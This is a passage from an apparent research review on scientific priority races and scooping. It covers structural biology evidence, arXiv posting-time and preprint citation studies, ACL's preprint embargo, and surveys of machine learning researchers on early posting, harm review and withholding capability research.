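In September 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and that a competitor then published the same result in *Science*. The 822 respondents were much more pessimistic about being scooped than the archive's records justify. The question described an unusually important paper and an early scoop, so the table also gives figures for the most similar real races.

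| | All projects in the archive | Cases most like the question | Scientists' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scoop between submission and publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped paper reaches publication | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Only 9% of those invited replied, and people who worry about scoops may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive can't detect, which would account for part of the gap in the first row. The gap in the last row is harder to explain, because the expected loss is about three times the average loss in the archive and four times the loss in the closest cases.

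In the timing model, a researcher with an active rival (λ = 0.2) will publish after about 2.5 months if they expect to keep only 41% of the credit after being scooped, but would wait 9.5 months if they knew the true share is about 80%.

### Haste on important projects

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein asked whether competition makes scientists rush. They first estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, using facts available in advance to predict how well cited a paper on it would be. These facts included the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain about 18% of the variation in actual citations, but they need only reflect what a scientist could have guessed when choosing the project.

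The archive also contains measures of how carefully each team worked. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index: the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data held back for testing, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. They measured time spent as the interval between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can take longer than everything else.

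They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished projects on them about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

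The gap in quality doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Much of the gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects from the same laboratory head, so careless scientists choosing glamorous proteins can't explain all of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison, which makes the evidence for faster work weaker than the evidence for worse work.

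Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins are more sought after because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race. Hill and Stein estimate that competition on this scale shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate depends on the assumption that human proteins differ from the others only in how much competition they attract. Human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler, which should raise the quality of their structures.

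### Researchers with less need of credit

The structural genomics groups are the most useful comparison. These are large, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they have published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder to study, it should fall as steeply in these groups as anywhere else.

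Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of protein importance, quality dropped by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories but only 0.26 in the structural genomics groups. Ordinary laboratories also spent less time on the more important proteins, while the structural genomics groups spent more. Hill and Stein attribute these differences to competition, which they estimate shortens work on an important protein by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

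The two kinds of team worked on different proteins, with structural genomics groups mostly taking on smaller and less studied ones. The comparison is still valid if important proteins are harder than less important ones by the same amount for both kinds of team, but nobody can check this directly. Structural genomics groups also published some papers and may have cared somewhat about priority, in which case 0.4 understates the effect.

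On average, though, the structural genomics groups deposited their structures sooner than ordinary laboratories did, after 0.6 years instead of 1.7. Their proteins were simpler, and they aimed to release data quickly. They also didn't need to wait for a paper, whereas ordinary laboratories usually deposit a structure once they have a manuscript ready. So the wish for credit can lead researchers to finish a contested project faster than an uncontested one, while the need to earn that credit through a paper delays both. People who want no credit might disclose sooner than researchers on either kind of project.

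Hill and Stein also ran an experiment on stated intentions. They asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish a project after promising early results. Some read that a rival team was very unlikely (less than a 10% chance), and others read that one was very likely (more than 90%). Those who read that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting, cutting back most on repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

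A larger version of the survey, with 8,237 replies, covered fields from ecology to condensed-matter physics. Researchers in every field said they would finish sooner if they thought they had a rival. They might behave differently on a real project, but Hill and Stein assigned the imaginary scenarios at random, so the difference in answers can't come from the kind of person who picks a competitive topic.

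### What carries over to machine learning

The survey did not cover computer science. Hill and Stein set out three conditions for their results to hold in other fields, and machine learning meets some of them better than others.

The effect depends on researchers agreeing in advance on which projects are important. In machine learning, benchmarks and famous open problems identify such projects, but a new line of research that nobody else has thought of offers much less to race for. Even where researchers do agree, the effect may be weaker than in structural biology. Hill and Stein asked scientists how likely it was that another team was working on the same project. In structural biology, the answers depended more on the project's importance than in any other field.

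Coming second must also carry a real penalty. The figure of 21% may be a poor guide to the penalty in machine learning, which could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because two teams that reach the same score by different methods may both have something to teach, whereas a protein has one correct structure, so a second paper adds little. It could be larger because a machine learning team that was a week from posting its preprint lacks the dated archive records that prove a losing team in structural biology worked independently, and colleagues may suspect it of copying. Journal editors also had great influence over who got attention in structural biology, because about 80% of those surveyed said they rarely or never circulated results before journal publication. Machine learning researchers can read both preprints long before a conference chooses between them.

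The third condition is that extra time improves the work. This is plausible when researchers use the time to run more experiments, test on other data and search for errors. It is less plausible when a result depends on a lucky idea, or when a training run has finished and the score won't change.

Repeating these studies in machine learning would be difficult. No rule requires a team to deposit its results before publishing, so a team that loses a race can abandon its paper without outsiders knowing it existed. Machine learning also has no record of when a project began, comparable to the date on which a biologist collected X-ray data, so researchers cannot tell a result that took three months from one that a team kept secret for a year. The field also has no agreed measure of how carefully a team worked, since benchmark scores measure how well a system performs and a hasty team can have the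 best system.

Poor quality also differs from early disclosure in that later work can repair much of the harm. A hasty protein structure is a worse answer to a question that everyone wanted answered, and other scientists can solve the protein again. Later deposits have made up about three-quarters of the quality loss that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. If a team publishes a method that attackers can use before defenders are ready, no later paper can restore the lost time. The harm may even be greater when the work is good, since a careful, complete description is easier to follow.

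The evidence on timing is therefore more relevant to capability disclosure than the evidence on quality. It suggests that competition shortens projects of one to two years by several months. The smaller estimates are based on what scientists did, and the largest on what they said they would do. How much those months matter for a dangerous capability depends on what the researchers would have done with them. The survey covered six kinds of checking, from repeating key experiments to proofreading, but none concerned possible harm to other people, so it is unclear whether a researcher in a hurry would skip a safety review before skipping a replication.

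## What arXiv timing shows

Machine learning has no archive of unpublished results like structural biology's, but arXiv records when authors submit each paper. Several groups have used these submission times to study when researchers post their work and what they gain by posting early.

### The daily deadline

arXiv announces new papers in batches. In the early 2000s, the period that the main studies cover, it closed each weekday's batch at 16:00 US Eastern time, announced it at 20:00, and listed the papers roughly in order of arrival. (The deadline is now 14:00.) A paper submitted at 15:59 came out that evening near the bottom of the list, while a paper submitted at 16:01 came out a day later near the top. The astrophysics list had about 30 papers a day, each with its full abstract, and readers saw only the first two without scrolling.

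An author who fears a rival has a reason to submit before arXiv's deadline, but one who mainly wants readers has a reason to wait until just after it, and many astronomers did. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that five times as many astrophysics papers arrived in the ten minutes after the 16:00 deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the half hour after it. From 2002 to 2004, 4.5% of the papers arrived in those ten minutes, which are 0.7% of a day. Waiting hardly weakened a later claim to priority, because arXiv keeps the time of submission, but it gave any rival an extra day to be seen first.

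The authors who waited were competing for positions that came with more citations. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, studied about 27,000 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2005. Papers at the top of the list received about 90 citations on average, while those in positions 10 to 40 received about 45. Both averages exclude the most cited papers and the many with few or no citations. Dietrich considered three explanations. Readers might pay more attention to the top of the list, authors might try harder to put their best papers there, or the deadline might favor Americans, who were at work at 16:00 and whose papers were already more highly cited. Dietrich ruled out the third because the effect was even stronger among European authors, for whom the deadline came late in the evening.

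Dietrich (2008) used submission times from arXiv's server logs to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of authors choosing which papers to rush to the top of the list. Among papers by American authors in the top three positions, those submitted within five minutes of the deadline received about 34 citations on average. Those submitted more than an hour and a half after the deadline, which had probably reached the top by luck, received 26. Papers far down the list received 22. Visibility therefore seems to explain about four of the 12 extra citations that the rushed papers received, and authors' choice of which papers to rush seems to explain the other eight.

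Haque and Ginsparg repeated the comparison with medians, which a few famous papers cannot distort, and added two areas of particle physics. The table shows the advantage of papers listed first over those further down.

| Field | Extra citations, all papers in first position | Extra citations, papers there by accident | Extra early downloads, all papers in first position | Extra early downloads, papers there by accident |
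|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

The papers that reached the top by accident come closest to a randomized trial in this literature. They got there because few authors had submitted early that day or because arXiv's staff had removed an earlier paper. For these papers too, one day at the top was associated with more citations years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers in the first days lead to a few early citations, which attract more. Most reading happened early. Nearly every paper had at least ten downloads on its first day, but after ten days fewer than 1% of astrophysics papers had that many in a day.

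In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) studied papers at the bottom of the arXiv list. They found a smaller burst of particle physics submissions just before the deadline and suggested that some authors wanted their papers out that night to claim precedence in a fast-moving field, while others may have needed a deadline to finish. In high-energy theory, papers submitted in the final 20 minutes and listed last had a median of 19.5 citations, compared with 8 for papers in the middle of the list. Last-minute papers in the neighboring field of phenomenology had no such advantage. Haque and Ginsparg speculated that theorists, who depend less on experiments, work faster and worry more about being scooped, but they had no direct evidence.

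Most computer scientists saw the list in a different order. Between 2002 and 2004, about 85% of those who read the daily listings on arXiv's website used a page that put the newest submissions first, so a paper submitted just before the deadline appeared at the top that evening. An author would have chosen those few minutes whether seeking attention or fearing a rival, so a study of list positions could not have distinguished the two motives.

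The newest study of this kind, Sharma and Desai (2026), is also about astronomy. It examined 37,173 papers that appeared in six journals between 2020 and 2023. In five of the journals, papers submitted to arXiv at weekends had median citation counts 12–26% lower than papers submitted on weekdays. Readers may overlook weekend papers because they all appear in Monday's long list, but people who submit at weekends may also differ from those who submit on weekdays. Sharma and Desai propose comparing weekend papers with those submitted after Friday's deadline, which appear in the same Monday list.

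None of these studies covers machine learning, whose researchers also find papers through social media, where arXiv's ordering matters less. The studies show that some scientists will adjust their timing by minutes or hours to get more credit. They also show that credit depends on attention as well as priority, since papers that landed at the top of the list by accident gained credit without being meaningfully earlier than their neighbors. But only a small minority of authors rushed, and they were choosing when to post a finished paper. The studies don't show whether anyone finishes a paper months sooner to get credit.

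### Do early preprints get more citations?

Studies in computer science usually compare papers posted before a conference accepts them with papers posted afterwards. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compares the two groups using 4,392 papers from 16 leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, held between 2007 and 2016. All were eventually accepted and posted on arXiv. Feldman and colleagues did not have every acceptance date, so they counted a paper as early if it was on arXiv within 28 days of the conference's submission deadline.

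They modeled the number of citations a paper received in the calendar year after the conference as

E[y | x] = exp(w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ),

where y is the number of citations, the x's are facts about the paper, and the w's are weights estimated from the data. The model allows for the wide spread of citation counts by treating them as draws from a negative binomial distribution. Three of the facts were controls: which conference accepted the paper, how long it had been on arXiv, and the highest h-index among its authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The fourth was whether the authors had posted early.

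Because the weights are inside an exponential, each one multiplies expected citations. The weight on early posting was 0.503, and e^0.503 is about 1.65, so early papers received about 65% more citations than otherwise similar late ones (95% interval: about 41% to 94%). The difference was 75% on a stricter count that excluded self-citations and passing mentions.

Feldman and colleagues warned that this finding was not causal. Their model had no measure of a paper's quality or its authors' affiliations, and researchers may post their best work first, as the astronomers seem to have done. Feldman and colleagues called for an experiment in which authors would agree to post early if randomly chosen.

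The 65% also doesn't measure what a researcher gains by beating a rival, because Feldman and colleagues did not match rival papers with each other. They motivated their study with a race between two researchers, only one of whom posts before acceptance, but many papers in their data may have had no close rival. The structural biology races are much better evidence about the value of priority, even though they come from another field.

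### Do early preprints help with acceptance?

Posting early might also help a paper get into a conference, since reviewers who see the preprint may be impressed by the names on it. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. ICLR publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the study could include both.

They found 1,486 papers that had been on arXiv before the reviewing deadline and matched each with a similar paper that had not. They matched the papers on 18 characteristics, including year, topic, text length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions. Before any correction for quality, early posting was associated with an acceptance rate about 10 percentage points higher. But the early papers also received more than twice as many citations over three years as their matches, which suggested that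 they were better papers.

To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used a negative control outcome, a second outcome that should depend on the same hidden qualities as the first but not on the treatment. Any difference in it between the groups is therefore a sign of those qualities. Their control outcome was whether a paper became highly cited within one, two or three years of first appearing in public. Counting from first appearance kept early papers from scoring higher merely because they had been available longer.

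They then subtracted one difference from the other:

effect = (difference in acceptance rate) − (difference in the share of papers that became highly cited).

Suppose that papers posted early were 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 7 points more likely to become highly cited. The method would attribute 7 of the 10 points to quality and 3 to early posting. This assumes that quality raises both rates by the same amount.

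Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect of early posting in nine ways, using three time windows and three definitions of "highly cited". The estimated effect was below 4 points in seven of them and statistically indistinguishable from zero in four. They considered the estimates that counted citations over three years and set a high bar for "highly cited" the most convincing. These were −2.6 and 2.2 points, neither statistically significant. They also found no evidence that posting early helped famous authors or leading institutions more than others.

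*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), an earlier study of ICLR, reported that papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that were visible on arXiv during review did better than their reviewers' scores would predict. The advantage for other institutions was too small to be statistically significant. The study covered a single year and picked out three universities, so it is weaker evidence than the matched comparison.

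Posting very early may even be a bad sign. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) analyzed 14,012 conference papers matched to arXiv preprints and found that those posted at submission or later had an acceptance rate 6.4 points higher than those posted before. A paper that has been public for months before a deadline may have been rejected by another conference, and some authors post because their paper has just been accepted. Either would produce this gap even if timing had no effect on reviewers.

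Posting a preprint early could do little for a paper's chance of acceptance but greatly increase its citations. A conference assigns each submission to a few reviewers, who have to read it whether or not they have heard of it, so early publicity gives the paper little extra exposure to them. Citations come from researchers across a whole field, who first have to know that the paper exists and then decide whom to credit for the idea. Being first should therefore matter more for citations than for acceptance.

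This is a problem for Elazar and colleagues, whose method works only if early posting does not itself increase citations. If it does, they subtracted too much, and the real effect on acceptance is larger than they estimated. They considered whether authors gain citations by flag-planting, but knew of no study showing this and doubted that it was common enough to spoil their results. That assumption may be reasonable in a study of acceptance, but it means that their small estimates are not evidence that flag-planting doesn't benefit authors.

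### The anonymity period in computational linguistics

For six years from 2018, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language processing, restricted when authors could post signed preprints. They could not post one, or update an existing one, from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision. ACL rejected papers that broke the rule. Authors could still post before the month began, although ACL encouraged them to wait. It banned updates to stop authors from evading the rule by "flag planting" with a placeholder version.

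The policy was meant mainly to protect anonymous review, but it also changed the race for priority. A team that finished five weeks before the deadline could post at once, while a team that finished three weeks before it had to wait until the end of the review. This gave teams a reason to post more than a month before the deadline, so the policy may have caused some preprints to appear earlier than they otherwise would have. A graduate student interviewed in *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) pointed out that researchers at better-resourced institutions were more able to finish early and get around the policy in this way.

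Authors under embargo also had to compete with people who were not. Yoav Goldberg (2023), a member of the ACL committee that reviewed the policy, argued in a personal essay that anyone working on a popular topic needs to post as soon as possible, because rivals can submit to machine learning conferences that allow preprints at any time. Goldberg called obeying the rules of anonymous review on such a topic "a failing strategy". If he is right, a single conference cannot do much to slow disclosure in a crowded area while others let authors post freely, and trying to do so puts its own authors at a disadvantage.

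ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023) asked members about letting authors post their papers at any time. Critics of the embargo said it particularly hurt early-career researchers, who could not promote their work and might see someone else publish something similar while they waited. ACL adopted the committee's recommendations on 12 January 2024 and dropped the embargo for later deadlines. Submissions still had to be anonymous, and ACL cautioned authors against publicizing their papers so widely that it could no longer find reviewers who didn't know who wrote them.

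Pranav and colleagues then searched arXiv for 46,923 papers published at ACL conferences and related ones between 2019 and 2025, and counted those posted before the submission deadline. The share rose from roughly 8% in 2019 to 19.9% in 2023, or about three points a year. It then jumped to 39.3% in 2024, when some papers had still been submitted under the old rule, and reached 47.8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 share would have been about 26%.

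Some of the extra 22 points may come from the faster pace of language model research in these years. A comparison with conferences that never had an embargo would help to separate this effect from that of the repeal. Still, a sudden doubling in the year of the repeal is hard to explain without the repeal. Authors could always post more than a month before the deadline, so much of the increase probably consists of papers posted in the month before it, which the old rule would have kept off arXiv until the review ended. For those papers, the repeal brought disclosure forward by the length of the review plus up to a month.

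These figures leave out papers posted after the deadline but before the decision, which can be a large group. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), more than 25% of submissions to ICML 2023 were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than 50% were there before the authors saw their reviews. Many researchers seem to finish a paper for the deadline and post it in the weeks after they submit it. If so, the conference calendar largely determines when they post, whether or not a rival is close to the same result.

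The repeal shows that many authors wanted to post earlier than the rule had allowed, but it can't show that they wanted to be first, because the reward for being first did not change in 2024. They may have feared being scooped, but they may also have wanted readers, a stronger job application or more favorable reviews.

The differences between institutions also have more than one explanation. In 2019, researchers at the 50 most prolific institutions posted before the deadline about as often as those at the least prolific ones. By 2025, the shares were 52.2% and 35.8%. Researchers at leading institutions may work on more crowded topics and so have more rivals to fear. They may also gain more from being recognized. In 1,923 reviews that Pranav and colleagues analyzed, papers from top-50 institutions received an average score of 3.47 out of 5 from reviewers who knew the authors and 3.21 from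 reviewers who did not. Papers from other institutions showed no significant difference.

That result is in tension with Elazar and colleagues' finding that early posting helped no group in particular, though the two studies used different conferences and outcomes. The reviews also covered only accepted papers, and reviewers may be more likely to recognize who wrote unusually strong work. Neither study rules out that some authors post early to gain an advantage in review, and those authors may have no rival in mind.

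### Dates, motives and capability papers

None of these studies distinguishes papers that report new capabilities from papers that do not. Elazar and colleagues sorted submissions by topic, but a topic such as language models includes both papers that introduce a more powerful system and papers that explain why existing systems fail. The benefits of posting early could be larger for capability papers, if more teams are pursuing the same result, or smaller, if a record score attracts attention whenever it appears. The studies also use the preprint date as the date of disclosure, but a company may have announced the system weeks earlier, and a preprint may leave out the code and model weights.

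Conference submission systems could provide much of the missing data. A submission is a dated record that a team had finished its work by the deadline, like a protein structure awaiting release. At conferences that keep submissions confidential, it stays hidden unless the authors post it themselves. Researchers with access to these records could link each submission to the date of its first public version and to the closest rival preprint. They would also need to label each paper by whether it reports a new capability, how much it discloses, and whether its authors work for a university or a company.

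Researchers with such data could check whether authors with a paper under review post it within days of a very similar preprint appearing. Comparable papers with no new rival would show how many would have been posted that week anyway. If university researchers were much more likely to post after a rival appeared, that would be good evidence that they post to protect their credit, since they usually have no product to sell. A larger effect for capability papers would show that the pressure is greatest there. ACL's records would provide a further check, because ACL did not let authors post papers during review before 2024 and has allowed it since.

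Measuring any secrecy before submission would still require training logs or the history of a team's code, and teams usually keep both private.

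## What machine learning researchers say about preprints and withholding

A preprint's date doesn't show why researchers posted it that day. Several groups have asked researchers directly, but they asked some about preprints and others about research that could cause harm.

### Reasons for posting early

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, or both. Seven were PhD students, five were professors, and the others were a master's student, a postdoc and a software engineer. The researchers recruited a few of them through a post on X and the rest by email. Each interview lasted about an hour.

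Thirteen of the 15 participants said that visibility mattered when they decided whether to post. They said that papers get lost at big conferences and that a preprint starts collecting citations sooner. Eleven complained that peer review was poor or too strict, and seven that it took too long. Nine described preprinting as the norm in their field. Some participants posted preprints to strengthen applications for PhD places, jobs or grants, though Zhou and colleagues don't report how many.

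Zhou and colleagues also give a count of 13 for the theme they call fear of scooping, but that is the number of participants who discussed how fast the field is growing and changing. The interview script included a question about this for everyone, so it isn't surprising that most discussed it. The paper identifies only four participants who connected preprints with scooping or with putting a date on an idea, and a fifth who worried that slow reviews would make a paper less novel. The script had no question about scooping, so these participants may well have raised it themselves.

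One of the four, a PhD student, recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. He thought either would have been scooped if its authors had not posted it. Because the dates were so close, the second team could show that it had worked independently, and neither team may have lost much. (In structural biology, Hill and Stein found that teams who finished within about a month of the winner lost no citations.) A team that waited for a conference decision would have been months behind, with no public evidence that it had the idea in time. A preprint can therefore protect the second team as well as the first, which gives both a reason to post as soon as they finish.

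Another PhD student said that people could once spend a year on a good problem, but now had to look for easier ones and either finish them quickly or drop them. This fits the models' predictions more closely than early posting does, because the work itself gets shorter.

Visibility is also partly about credit. Seven participants saw preprints as a way to collect citations as a form of recognition, though a paper can earn citations without being first. Researchers who post preprints because it is the norm may not be trying to publish first, but earlier researchers may have started the custom to avoid being scooped. If so, people would probably keep posting early for some time even if the reward for being first shrank.

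Participants gave all these reasons after the fact, and some reasons are easier to admit than others. The scientists Merton studied disliked being seen to want credit, and wanting "visibility" sounds better than wanting "recognition". Zhou and colleagues also say that their participants had strong opinions about preprints and peer review, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each motive is in the field.

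An older survey separated two of the motives more clearly. Foster, Hearst and colleagues (2017) collected 623 complete responses from language researchers, equal to about 20% of the ACL's membership, for their *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing*. Of these respondents, 134 sometimes posted papers before acceptance, and they could choose several reasons. The most popular was "To publicize my research as soon as I think it is ready", which 80% chose. "To timestamp the ideas in the paper" was also popular. Graduate students posted preprints more than anyone else, with 56% doing so at least sometimes, compared with 36–45% in other groups. This may be because people early in their careers have the most to lose from being scooped, but students may also just need attention more.

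Foster and colleagues also found that a rival's preprint can hurt an author in peer review. Among the 472 respondents who had reviewed for the association, 14% said they penalized papers for not citing a very relevant preprint, and 20% for not comparing results with one.

Pranav and colleagues surveyed 75 language researchers through mailing lists and social media between September and November 2025. They asked how the end of ACL's embargo on preprints had influenced respondents' careers, and about 51% ticked "I like that I can share my work sooner (and not get scooped)". This option combines two reasons that Foster and colleagues had kept separate, so someone who wanted readers and had no rival would probably have ticked it too.

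About 59% of the same respondents ticked "Everything is moving too fast". Among the 24 at the most prolific institutions, 58% ticked the first statement and 67% the second, so at least a quarter ticked both. Competing researchers could easily agree with both, since each benefits from being able to post early but has to keep up with everyone else who does.

### How many people see a preprint

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) measured visibility by surveying reviewers at two 2021 conferences, ICML and EC (a smaller conference on economics and computation). In an anonymous survey, they asked reviewers one question, "did you search for any of your assigned papers on the Internet?", and told them not to count papers they had come across by accident. At ICML, 753 of 4,699 reviewers answered (16%), and 36% of those said yes. At EC, 97 of 190 answered (51%), and 42% of those said yes. The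 true shares could be higher, because reviewers who had broken anonymity may have been less willing to reply.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked reviewers whether they had already seen particular papers outside the review process. ICML required an answer, so a low response rate was not a problem there. The analysis covered 1,934 submissions that were on arXiv before review ended. Reviewers had seen the paper in 8.4% of 7,594 cases. The figure was 10.9% for papers with an author from one of the ten top-ranked institutions, ranked by their number of ICML papers the year before, and 7.2% for the rest. The correlation between rank and visibility was only 0.06, but it was statistically significant. At EC, the figures were 22% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance.

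Preprints from famous institutions are somewhat more visible, though most reviewers in the same area still won't have seen them. Researchers at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post before review ended. Some of their extra visibility may come from working on more fashionable topics.

In the ICML data, reviewers had seen 8.6% of the papers posted more than a month before the submission deadline and 8.1% of those posted during the last month. The extra time online brought hardly any more readers from this group, which fits Haque and Ginsparg's finding that most reading on arXiv happens in the first few days. The two groups of papers may differ in other ways. Still, it seems that an author who only wants readers would lose few by waiting a few weeks, though waiting would be risky for an author who fears a rival. Visibility is a good reason to post before a conference decision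 that is months away, but a weaker reason to post this week instead of next month.

### Withholding for credit and withholding for safety

Researchers may also withhold work to protect their credit or other people. Some of the clearest recent testimony about protecting credit comes from mathematics. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent described losing a moderate result to a group that used AI, and another said they had loved sharing ongoing work but were now afraid to.

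Most evidence on withholding for safety is about attitudes. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed in September and October 2019 to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, of whom 524 (17%) completed at least part. The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what the team published. Respondents then said whether machine learning institutions, including firms, governments and universities, "should practice pre-publication review", taking into account the time this would take researchers.

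Of the 373 who answered, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, while 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. The majority thus supported a fairly small commitment, since an hour's discussion would not put researchers behind their competitors. A decision to wait several months or to leave out the method would be a bigger sacrifice, and the question mentioned only leaving out the method, as an example.

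Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers should be encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

| Part of the research | Average rating, all respondents | Respondents in academia | Respondents in industry |
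|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Results | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Algorithms | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Code | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Training data | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Trained model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. Respondents felt less obliged to share code and models, which are the parts that save an attacker the most work. Publishing a method but withholding the model weights would offend few of them, while withholding results or methods would go against a strong norm. However, Zhang and colleagues asked whether researchers must share, not when, so someone who thinks that methods must always be shared might still accept a six-month delay.

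Respondents who gave higher priority to AI safety research were more likely to support pre-publication review, but they were no less in favor of openness. They seem to have thought of review as a check on the occasional dangerous paper.

About 80% of the respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a sample of people who didn't reply, and the respondents were more junior. The survey is seven years old, and respondents were thinking of much weaker systems than today's.

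Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, asked language researchers about their behavior as well as their attitudes concerning dual use, which they defined as the deliberate use of research for a harmful purpose that its creators did not intend. They advertised the survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 finished, and 62.5% of those 48 worked in academia.

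Kaffee and colleagues surveyed 48 researchers about dual use. 77% said it was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse, respondents most often said they did nothing (31.8%). Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse, and some limited access to their work. People interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the typical researcher may do less to prevent it.

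Respondents mostly considered misuse while choosing a project and while writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Many researchers post preprints in the weeks after submission, so they may be giving misuse little thought when they make the work public.

The most recent survey is even smaller. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, wrote to a mailing list of 400–500 researchers in October 2024 and received 23 replies. He asked open-ended questions about possible harms and how to reduce them. Respondents suggested better detection of machine-written text, ethical review of research proposals, and releasing as much as possible as open source so that others could examine it. He lists no suggestions to delay or withhold results. Two respondents rejected the premise, and one of them called the question ridiculous.

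What researchers say about withholding can be compared with what they publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, which have obvious potential for misuse. Of these papers, 57% acknowledged that potential and 15% reported a specific countermeasure. The study also found that 43% did not release their code. None gave security as the reason, and their authors may have wanted to keep an advantage over rivals. The sample can't include work that researchers decided not to publish, so it probably understates how much they withhold.

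### Whether the same people hold both views

Two surveys, conducted six years apart, suggest that many researchers support harm review (59% in one) and that many are glad to post early to avoid being scooped (51% in the other). Even if both samples perfectly represented the same population, as few as 10% of researchers might hold both views.

A researcher could consistently hold both views. Zhang and colleagues asked what institutions in general should do, whereas a researcher with a finished paper decides only for one team. If rivals would not wait, that researcher could sincerely support a rule that slowed everyone down and still post the paper immediately.

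The 2017 preprint survey offers some support for the idea that many researchers would accept a delay in releasing papers if it applied to their colleagues as well. Foster and colleagues asked whether people would still submit to ACL if it banned preprints before acceptance, and 87% said they probably would. When asked which reviewing models they wanted, 240 of the 623 respondents chose such a ban. However, they were thinking of anonymous review rather than harm, and a ban at one association doesn't bind rivals who submit elsewhere.

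None of these surveys asked the same people about both scooping and harm. Zhang and colleagues came closest by asking one sample about openness and harm review, but their published questions on AI governance did not mention rivals. The interview script of Zhou and colleagues and the questionnaire of Pranav and colleagues had no question about harm review. Neither Kaffee and colleagues nor van Miltenburg report any answers about competition.

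Hill and Stein's survey experiment could be adapted to fill the gap. Machine learning researchers would imagine they had just finished a result that attackers could misuse. They would be randomly assigned to read either that a rival was close to the same result or that no rival was likely. All would then say how many weeks they would spend on a harm review and which parts of the work they would publish. If those with a rival allowed less time, that would be evidence that fear of being scooped reduces the care researchers say they favor. A third group could read that the rival had to wait for a review of the same length, which would test whether a shared rule removes the pressure.

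## Leaderboards and record scores

Machine learning researchers compete for credit both for ideas and for record scores. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a benchmark or by users' votes. Setting a record requires less disclosure than publishing a paper, but researchers can lose the credit for it much faster.

### How a record becomes credit

Guillemin and Schally each had a reasonable claim to have discovered the hormone TRF, because their colleagues could disagree about what counted as discovering it. A record score leaves less room for such disputes, because it has a date and anyone can look it up and compare it with other scores on the same tasks. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, two teams finished in July 2009 with the same score on the hidden test data. Netflix gave the $1 million to the team that had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

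Record scores also matter to researchers' careers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes benchmarks as a measure of progress toward shared goals. Because other researchers see an advance on a benchmark as progress for the whole field, the paper calls such an advance "an important form of social capital" for judging individual researchers.

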